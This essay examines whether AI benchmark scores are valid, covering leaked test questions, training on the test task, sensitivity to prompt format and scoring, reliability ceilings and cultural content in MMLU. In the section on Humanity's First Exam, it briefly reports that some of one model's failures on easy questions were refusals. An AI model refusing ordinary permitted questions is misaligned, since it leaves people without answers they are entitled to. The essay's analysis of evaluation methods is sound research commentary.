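They repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3. Training it on four copies of every question from four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. The researchers then continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about two points.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, partly explains this forgetting. Each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps only about 5% of an early update's direct contribution remains. Bordt and colleagues found that their model forgot questions even faster than this. From the published settings for OLMo-7B and an assumed decay strength for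 Meta's Llama 3 405B, they infer that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. A leak during most of Llama 3's training could therefore still have left a trace.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that the effect of leaked questions fades with further training, although some of the effect may have remained for questions seen 144 times.

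These results refute the assumption that any leaked question invalidates a score, but they are less reassuring about the leaks that auditors have found. Bordt and colleagues inserted exact copies and did not test reworded ones. The models remembered best when the copies were spread evenly through training, as one would expect copies of a popular question from the web to be. The ZebraLogic copies were in the last phase of Olmo 3's training, so no later phase could erase their effect. In the models trained from scratch, the researchers measured the gap between leaked and held-out questions, so they would have missed a gain on both. Their OLMo-7B experiment avoids this last problem by comparing the model with itself before the leak.

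Whether memorizing test questions helps a model also depends on what it has to produce. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a set of competition problems that require full written solutions. They pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. To get reliable scores, they had to fix a widely used evaluation harness that marked about 30% of MATH's reference solutions wrong.

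Including up to about 10 copies of the test questions in the training data barely changed the score, but around 100 copies made it jump. The jump came entirely from memorisation, since accuracy fell back to about zero at every reported level of contamination when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. At a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, because one stray word can disrupt a long recitation.

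This looks like the opposite of what happened on MuSR, where practice raised scores as much on unseen questions as on practiced ones. Starting ability may explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were far too small to solve competition problems, so they could only reproduce memorized answers, while Olmo 3 already got two thirds of MuSR right and could build on that. If so, experiments on tiny models underestimate how much practice helps large ones with new questions. Nobody has published a controlled experiment of this kind on a model near the size of today's leading systems, and training even one extra copy of such a model would be extremely expensive.

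### New questions and altered ones

Outsiders who can't retrain a model can still test it on questions it cannot have seen. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the originals in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop more. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

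In the same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Their paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, reports that accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. It fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. This second drop is hard to explain by a leak, because a model that had merely memorised the original answer would still be correct. The models seem to be weak at working out which facts matter, a skill that GSM8K mostly doesn't test, though a test of mathematical reasoning should.

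Both studies tested models that are now well out of date. The best comparison for newer models is on coding tasks. MaxxBench, a benchmark from October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

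Qin and colleagues take the substantial drops of 13 and 16 points as a sign that leading models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks. But an extra requirement can also make a task harder, which could explain why the two models fell by similar amounts. Testing a model that had certainly never trained on the original tasks could distinguish the two explanations, because only added difficulty could lower its score. Altering questions doesn't always lower scores, either. All three leading models did slightly better when Anthropic altered questions from the chart test CharXiv.

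When a model gets an edited task wrong, its answer is more informative about leakage if it would have been right for the original version. Qin and colleagues describe a report from R40 Research on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work at a computer's command line. In 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 treated rules from the benchmark's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor never did. When the testers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule, and greater difficulty can't explain that error.

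Memory accounts for some correct answers, but that doesn't mean models can do nothing else. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests that stronger claim. Many people now use "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, for the view that a language model only reproduces superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described the rules of invented languages in plain English and asked models to follow them, with no examples to imitate. They chose rules that conflict with patterns common in real text, so a model that relied on familiar word patterns would tend to get these tasks wrong.

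Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. A leak is very unlikely to explain these results, so they are good evidence that language models can abstract a rule from a description and apply it. The study tested only a handful of models, including GPT-4o from 2024, and their performance varied widely. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that such abstraction exists, not that models reason as people do. They also warn that success on a benchmark can come without construct validity, because a plausible answer looks the same whichever process produced it. Their results don't make a contaminated score valid, since a model that can work out an answer may still have remembered it.

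### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training a model on the kind of task it will face. For example, they can mix question-and-answer exercises into pretraining, or choose the training data that gives the best results on benchmarks. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this training on the test task, and they don't consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and it became normal practice.

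Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how far this explains differences between 56 base models. They fitted the models' scores with the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

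Then they trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. Afterwards θ was half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by giving this extra training to only one of two copies of each older model. The copies with the extra training scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K.

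Leaked test questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers tested whether leakage or practice with multiple-choice questions explained it better. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the standard procedure, which selects the answer that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the answer options in the prompt, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized questions should have helped under both procedures. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the newer models' lead there shrank to less than a point. A good part of the differences between models on MMLU at that time reflected practice with multiple-choice questions rather than the knowledge the benchmark was designed to measure.

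Adjusting for practice also changes comparisons between families of models. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and a third family, Pythia, did no better than guessing. With equal practice, all three followed nearly the same trend. The improvement since November 2023 in model performance for a given amount of computation was about a sixth as large as it had appeared.

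Newer models still had practical advantages. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, for about the same training computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. Companies have also kept increasing training computation, and accuracy still rose with it after the adjustment. But the adjusted scores no longer support the inference that a newer family has a superior ability that its makers discovered and others lack. The adjustment is hard to apply to the best current systems, because equal practice requires training every model in the comparison, and companies restrict how outsiders can retrain closed models.

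### Do private tests last longer?

If leaks and memorisation were the main reason why benchmarks wear out, tests with private questions should last longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this difference in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the best models are too close together to tell the models apart. Their index is

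S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they separate. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private tests did not differ significantly. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is a poor defence.

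However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal even a big difference. Even if private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, there would be about a 25% chance that at least two of the four were saturated.

The index also has a low threshold for treating scores as indistinguishable. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers use the square root of the number of questions when they estimate the error, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the top five scores on such a test run from 88% to 92%, the index is about 0.75 and the test counts as saturated. The ordinary standard error of that four-point gap is 1.3 points, so most statisticians would say that the first and fifth models differ.

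Even with more private tests and a stricter index, saturation would be a poor measure of leaks. Top scores also bunch together when models have mastered the task, which can happen as easily on a private test as on a public one. A leak that lifted one company's model could instead spread the top scores out. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that secrecy will keep a benchmark useful for long, but it can't show that public scores are free of inflation. Keeping questions private prevents a developer from training on those exact questions but not from training on the test task, which was enough to produce a 22-point gap on GSM8K.

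## Experiments that change the wording or format of a question

An examiner who keeps a new multiple-choice question private until the test still has to decide how to present it to a model. The examiner has to word the instruction, put it before or after the question, order the options, and label them with letters or numbers. If the model sees a few solved examples first, the examiner also has to choose what separates them, such as a comma or a new line. None of these choices changes the problem, and papers often don't report them.

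The examiner also has to choose how to read the answer. One method lets the model write a reply and has a program search it for a letter. Another, likelihood scoring, takes the option the model gives the highest probability. MMLU's original procedure compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, while other harnesses don't list the options and compare the probabilities of their full text as continuations of the question. Likelihood scoring works even for a base model that can't follow instructions, but it can miss knowledge that the model would word differently. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb from the air, and the correct option is "CO2". A model that gives "carbon dioxide" a high probability may give "CO2" a low one and lose the point, although both name the same gas.

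Early studies found that the wording and format of a question can greatly affect scores. When Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied the formatting of prompts, accuracy on some tasks changed by up to 76 points, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) describes two more results from 2024. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for many tasks and concluded that a score from one prompt is a single draw from a wide distribution, and that researchers should report the full distribution. Norah Alzahrani and colleagues altered the setup behind a public leaderboard, and models moved by several places.

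### Does the instability come from the model or the scorer?

Most of these researchers attributed the instability to the models, but Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it comes from the scoring. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that differed in wording, labels and how they asked for an answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models by likelihood. Then they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each model's written reply matched the correct answer.

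On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, likelihood scoring gave Google's Gemma 2 anything from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28, or 28 percentage points. With the judge it was 0.005, or half a point, around an average of 90%. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 with the judge. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

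The order of the models also varied less between templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and −1 when they reverse it. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if 60% of template pairs gave the same order and the rest differed by one such swap.

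But ARC-Challenge is their best case. For the same four models, the judge raised the correlation to only 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, and to only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. A judge also isn't always necessary. On the competition problems in MATH, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

Human markers checked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the reply was right under some templates and wrong under others. This happened with 14% of questions even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's total score barely changed. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so Hua and colleagues have good evidence that the total score is stable, but not that the model answers each question consistently.

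Parupudi looked at individual questions and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations each paired one of six option orders with one of four formats, and the answer was taken from the model's reply. The other two used likelihood scoring. Gemma 4 31B scored 89% under one configuration and 31% under another, and four of the 12 models ranked first under at least one configuration.

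Likelihood scoring probably produced the 31%, since it put Gemma 4 31B ninth or tenth of the 12 models, but it doesn't explain the whole range. Numbered options also lowered this model's score. Parupudi lists the top two models for every configuration, and in one with numbered options the runner-up scored 52.5%. Gemma 4 31B was not in the top two, so it scored at most 52.5%. Its scores would therefore span at least 36 points even without likelihood scoring, compared with 58 points when it is included.

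The claim about four winners depends more on likelihood scoring. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B each came first only once, under likelihood scoring, by one question and three questions respectively. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 14B won the other 24 configurations, mostly by comfortable margins. Gemma won all 12 that used plain or bracketed letters, and Qwen won all six that used numbers. An evaluator who rejected likelihood scoring could therefore still make either Gemma or Qwen win by changing the labels.

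It isn't clear that the models got worse when the options were numbered. The harness cut replies off after eight tokens, looked for a number from 1 to 4, and marked the answer wrong if it found none. The program for letters capitalised the reply before looking for A, B, C or D, so it could take "It is a mammal" as a choice of option A. Parupudi leaves it to future work to separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, and none of the 26 configurations used a judge. A better scorer might therefore remove much of the instability.

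The two papers agree that the scoring method matters most. The models Parupudi tested averaged 75% under the standard configuration. On average, they answered 60% of the questions correctly under all six option orders, 40% under all four formats, and only 31% under all three scoring methods (one based on the model's written reply and two based on likelihood). The papers disagree about whether likelihood scoring is a fair test. Parupudi includes it because widely used evaluation software uses it by default. For chat models, Hua and colleagues seem to have the better case, because people use these models by reading what they write.

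Parupudi also argues that unstable questions "manufacture" the order of the leaderboard. In the ten pairs of neighbouring models that have a gap between them, the gap almost disappears on questions that both models answer consistently. This is a strict test, because a question can separate two models only if, under all 26 configurations, one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Mixtral 8x7B beat Llama 3.2 3B under every configuration, yet its lead still counts as manufactured. Actual reversals are better evidence that a ranking is unreliable. Gemma 4 12B is slightly ahead of Qwen3 14B under the standard configuration, but behind it under 21 of the 26.

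### One set of replies, two scores

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows that a scoring program can make reasoning appear to ruin a model's accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, and average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came from their scoring program, which accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. A program that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is" scored the same replies at 76%. When each model could add a single letter after its reasoning, the average was 81%.

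Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that models did worse on two simple classification tasks, naming the topic of a short news story and saying whether a short film review is positive, when the instruction was moved away from the text. Accuracy fell for all five models on both tasks, by 6 to 47 points. The same change made little difference on two benchmarks with longer questions, including ARC-Challenge. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a single sentence without an instruction beside it may look like text to continue, but they didn't test this. Nobody has traced the effect to the scorer, but scoring may play a part, because Mistral 7B fell to 43% on the film reviews, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

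### Separators, synonyms and option order

Su and colleagues tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator between solved examples in the prompt, and changed nothing else. The best and worst MMLU scores differed by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. They could rank any of the three models first by choosing the right character. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to this choice. On a test of common sense, the gap was 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

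GPT-4o had the widest range of MMLU scores, from 33% when a question mark separated the examples to 79% when an at sign did. But a range depends on the two most extreme results and can only grow as researchers try more characters. GPT-4o averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half the variance, so its score was much steadier with most separators than the 46-point range suggests. Simple precautions also help. A new line was among the best separators, and telling Qwen which character separated the examples raised its score by 14 points.

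The effects of rewording the question itself are harder to interpret, because rewording can change its meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite three benchmarks, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. They conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract knowledge of language.

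An example from Kostić and colleagues suggests another explanation. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The rewriting model changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Psychologists know the theory by its name, so the new version tests something slightly different, and a good psychology student might hesitate too. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but report no human check that it did.

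The removal of technical terms could also explain why larger models' MMLU scores fell more. A model that knows a term can do worse without it, while the smallest models already scored at or below the guessing rate on the original questions, so their scores had little room to fall. Memorised questions would produce a similar pattern, so the 7.7 points alone don't measure a weakness in understanding language.

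Replacing words with synonyms hardly changed the MMLU ranking, reversing the order of only about 1% of model pairs. Rearranging sentences reversed about 6 or 7% of pairs on SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases. Wording is therefore a bigger concern when choosing between two close competitors on those two tests than on MMLU.

Shuffling the answer options doesn't change the wording of the question or the answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that each appeared in every position and counted how often a model changed its answer.

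| Model | MMLU questions with a changed answer | ARC-Challenge questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 30% |

A model can change its answers when the options are reordered without preferring a particular position. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on nearly a quarter of the MMLU questions but was about equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. The total score can therefore stay about the same while many answers change. In Parupudi's data, Gemma 4 31B's score with plain letter labels varied by just over one point across the six orders.

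Consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. Hanna and Feng tried a method in which the model answers without seeing the options and a program picks the option closest in meaning. The order of the options can't affect the model's answers, but accuracy fell significantly. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its MMLU accuracy by 6.5 points but left the share of changed answers about the same.

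Stronger reasoning models are much less affected by changes in wording and format. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, a reasoning exam for applicants to American law schools. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and a third allowed only a letter as the response. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% across the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five questions. For a small model with 7 billion parameters, shuffling changed the result on 308 questions, although its overall score moved by less than a percentage point.

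The scores were stable partly because they were high, which left few uncertain questions where a shuffle could change the answer. A confusing format could still have lowered a score of 98%, as a question mark lowered GPT-4o's, but none of these prompts did. Ku's variations were milder than Su's odd separators, so the two studies don't show how a newer model would respond to the worst formats.

### What instability costs in validity

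A test that gives a different order of models with every template can't follow any construct closely. Classical test theory, the traditional statistical account of test scores, makes this precise. It treats a score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Let C be the construct, such as reasoning ability. If the error has nothing to do with C, it adds variation to the scores without adding any connection to the construct, and the algebra gives

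corr(X, C) = corr(T, C) × √reliability

The correlation between the true score and the construct can't exceed 1, so the square root of the reliability is the highest correlation that the test can have with any construct. Two equivalent forms of a test correlate with each other at the level of the reliability. If each template counts as a form, the rank correlations that Hua and colleagues found for the four open models give these ceilings:

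| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Ceiling | Judge | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With likelihood scoring, a single-template ARC-Challenge score could share at most 30% of its variance with reasoning ability, or with anything else. Changing the scorer raises that limit to 92%. The higher limit doesn't show that the score shares anywhere near 92% of its variance with reasoning ability, since a reliable test can measure the wrong thing, as the arithmetic test in Finnish did.

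These figures are rough because the data only partly meet the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that all templates measure the same true score with equal error, and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the construct. It also applies to ordinary correlations of scores, while Hua and colleagues report average rank correlations among only four models. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. Adding the three commercial models raised the judge's figure on GPQA Diamond from 0.50 to 0.90, probably because the larger group varied more in ability and was easier to rank. The ceiling would be lower for a comparison of similarly able models at the top of a leaderboard.

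Agreement across templates can also hide an error that they all share. Gemma 4 31B came first under every configuration with plain or bracketed letters, so an evaluator who tried only those 12 configurations would have found perfect agreement about the winner. If the letters gave Gemma an advantage, this agreement would hide the bias. The variants in a reliability study need to differ in the ways that real uses do.

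Averaging scores over several templates makes them more reliable if the templates' errors are independent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k equivalent forms, each with reliability r, as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging over twelve templates, each with a reliability of 0.30, would give a reliability of 0.84 and raise the ceiling on the score's correlation with other measures from 0.55 to 0.92. Reporting such an average is therefore an easy improvement, though it would not remove errors that a bad scorer makes every time.

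### Easy questions for the newest models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or more than a year old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants keep the same task but change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, and their answers can differ from the original's.

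Each model answered every question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues at Google estimated the chance that a model answers correctly on a single try, at least once in four tries, and on all four tries at every version in a family, which requires 16 correct answers.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
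| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable, because a single mistake fails the family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It reached 92.4% because it kept missing the same few questions, and extra tries hardly helped.

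Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. The questions therefore aren't a fair sample of easy tasks, and models probably fail less often on everyday questions. But most of the tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions, so the results don't simply repeat the failures used to select them.

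About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. The exam therefore casts more doubt on high scores as evidence of dependable vision than as evidence of verbal or mathematical reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% of the mathematical and algorithmic families completely right, compared with 90% of the visual ones.

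### Could a model have the ability and still fail?

Defenders of high scores can reply that an error doesn't prove a lack of ability. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says or understands on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. By the same reasoning, a model that fails after a change of punctuation may still have the ability the test is meant to measure.

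The reply is convincing when removing an obstacle restores the score without making the problem easier. The models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested had written the correct answers, but a faulty program missed them. In Humanity's First Exam, small models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Some of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were refusals or cut-off answers, and counting these as correct would raise its family score by three points.

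Kelly and colleagues go further and conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability. Their main reason is that the top 12 models almost always got at least one of 16 answers in a family right. This is a weak test of competence, because someone who guessed with a one-in-four chance of being right would pass it 99% of the time. Getting one version right also doesn't show that a model can answer the others. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and such repeated failures are hard to dismiss as slips.

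The distribution of the failures is better evidence. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any failures had them in only one of the four versions, whereas a model that couldn't count, for instance, should fail at counting more generally. But different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version and did much better on the other three. That version may require an extra ability that the models lack, such as seeing a partly hidden object.

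Giving a model more time to reason helps distinguish slips from gaps in competence. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on mathematical and algorithmic task families rose from 55% to 97.5%. It could evidently do these tasks but had made slips when reasoning briefly. On visual families, its score rose only from 67% to 70%. If the model hasn't seen the picture correctly, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts, so the failure is better described as a gap in competence.

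Intelligence matters to most people because it lets them expect success on new problems. An ability that depends on the right separator in the prompt supports that expectation only where someone supplies the separator. A company whose software always uses one tested format can ignore failures in other formats, but a claim about general intelligence covers all formats, so failures caused by the format count against it more heavily.

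People are also sensitive to wording. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the description gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome over a gamble. When it gave the number of deaths, 22% did, although the outcomes were the same in both versions. Few would conclude that the participants lacked intelligence. But the wording changed what people noticed about the problem, so the experiment is a poor parallel for a model that does worse because a question mark separates two examples.

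A fairer comparison would give people and models the same items in the same variants. Humanity's First Exam comes close, but it tested people only on the original questions, so it is unknown whether the variants that models get wrong are also hard for people. Four people answered each original question with pen and paper, typically in about a minute, and were right 90.8% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved, which biases this figure upward, the opposite of the bias in the models' scores. Even at that rate, people who made random slips would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time, so one would not expect a person to be perfectly consistent. People also made different kinds of mistakes from the models. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects easy.

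## Studies of the cultural content of test questions

Test items given to both people and models can depend on cultural knowledge that not all test-takers share, a problem psychologists first met when comparing people with each other. During the First World War, the US Army gave recruits a written intelligence test that included a question about what Christy Mathewson was famous for. Most American-born recruits knew he was a baseball player, but many recent immigrants did not. In 1938 the British psychologist John Raven published Progressive Matrices, a test without words. Each item shows a pattern with a missing piece, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it.

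Raymond Cattell called his wordless intelligence test "culture-free" in 1940 and later renamed it "culture fair". The change was wise, because upbringing still affects scores on such tests, even though they let examiners assess people who don't share a language. James Flynn reported in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) that Dutch conscripts gained about 20 IQ points on a version of Raven's test between 1952 and 1982. Genes can't have changed that fast, so schooling and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles are likelier causes. ARC-AGI's coloured grids closely resemble Raven's matrices, and developers can train models on such puzzles too.

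A difference in average scores doesn't prove that an item is unfair, because one group may know more about the subject. Psychologists therefore look for differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Suppose Finnish and Brazilian pupils are equally good at arithmetic, and a test asks how many minutes of play there are in two ice hockey matches. More Finnish pupils will answer 120 because they are more likely to know that a match has three periods of 20 minutes, so the item partly measures knowledge of hockey.

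AI researchers are often less exact about what is unfair. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 recent papers and found that many don't properly define bias or say whom it harms. A critic who calls a benchmark culturally biased may mean that its questions favour some models over others, that its scores are a poor guide for users in other countries, or that it treats one culture's knowledge as intelligence. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be true when the others are false.

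### American content in MMLU

The most thorough study of a benchmark's cultural content is by Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*. They had 200 professional and volunteer annotators review 2,850 questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The annotators marked whether answering correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region, or a dialect of English. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it.

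This procedure classified 792 questions (28%) as culturally sensitive, meaning that they needed at least one of the three kinds of knowledge. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, followed by South Asian culture with 4%. North America (64.5%) and Europe (20.4%) together accounted for 84.9% of the region labels. The United States accounted for 73.9% of the questions about Western culture.

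The sensitive questions make up 68% of the humanities sample, 35% of the social sciences and about 3% of science, technology and mathematics. All 50 questions from the Moral Scenarios subject count as sensitive because their instructions ask about moral standards in the US.

Singh and colleagues overstate their result when they say at one point that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures. More than half of the sensitive questions have only a region label. About 355 questions, or 12% of the sample, have a culture label, alone or with another label, and some of these concern non-Western cultures. The 28% figure also gives every subject equal weight. In the actual MMLU, some subjects have many more questions than others, and Moral Scenarios is one of the largest, so the share in the full test may be higher.

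*MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated MMLU into dozens of languages and had GPT-4o flag translated questions that no longer suited the target language's culture, for example because the correct answer might change. GPT-4o flagged about 2%. This is compatible with the previous study's much higher figure because MMLU has a good deal of American content, but few of its questions become unsuitable when translated. A question about the US Constitution requires American knowledge, but its answer is the same in Swahili.

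### Do the questions favour some models?

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the sensitive questions and the remaining "agnostic" ones, in up to 42 languages. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the agnostic questions, by 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 changed rank on the sensitive questions, by 7.3 places. They take the difference as a sign that cultural content distorts rankings.

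But the group sizes alone would produce such a difference. A model's overall score covers 792 sensitive and 2,058 agnostic questions, so it lies closer to the agnostic score. If a model gets 60% of the sensitive questions and 50% of the agnostic ones right, its overall score is 52.8%, which is 7.2 points from its sensitive score and 2.8 from its agnostic score. The ratio between these distances is always 2,058 to 792, or 2.6, whatever the questions are about. If the researchers had split the questions at random into groups of these sizes, the ranking on the smaller group would also tend to move more.

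The sensitive questions also come from a different mix of subjects. More than half are from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the agnostic ones, so a model that is good at philosophy and poor at physics will rank higher on the sensitive questions even if it has no cultural advantage. The mix of subjects also explains why models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which would be surprising if cultural knowledge were their weak point. A smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind in every language, gives a fairer comparison. On that version, the models did worse on the sensitive questions, and Singh and colleagues report that the rankings still changed more on them, especially in languages with little text online. Culture therefore seems likely to have some effect, but the headline figures don't measure it.

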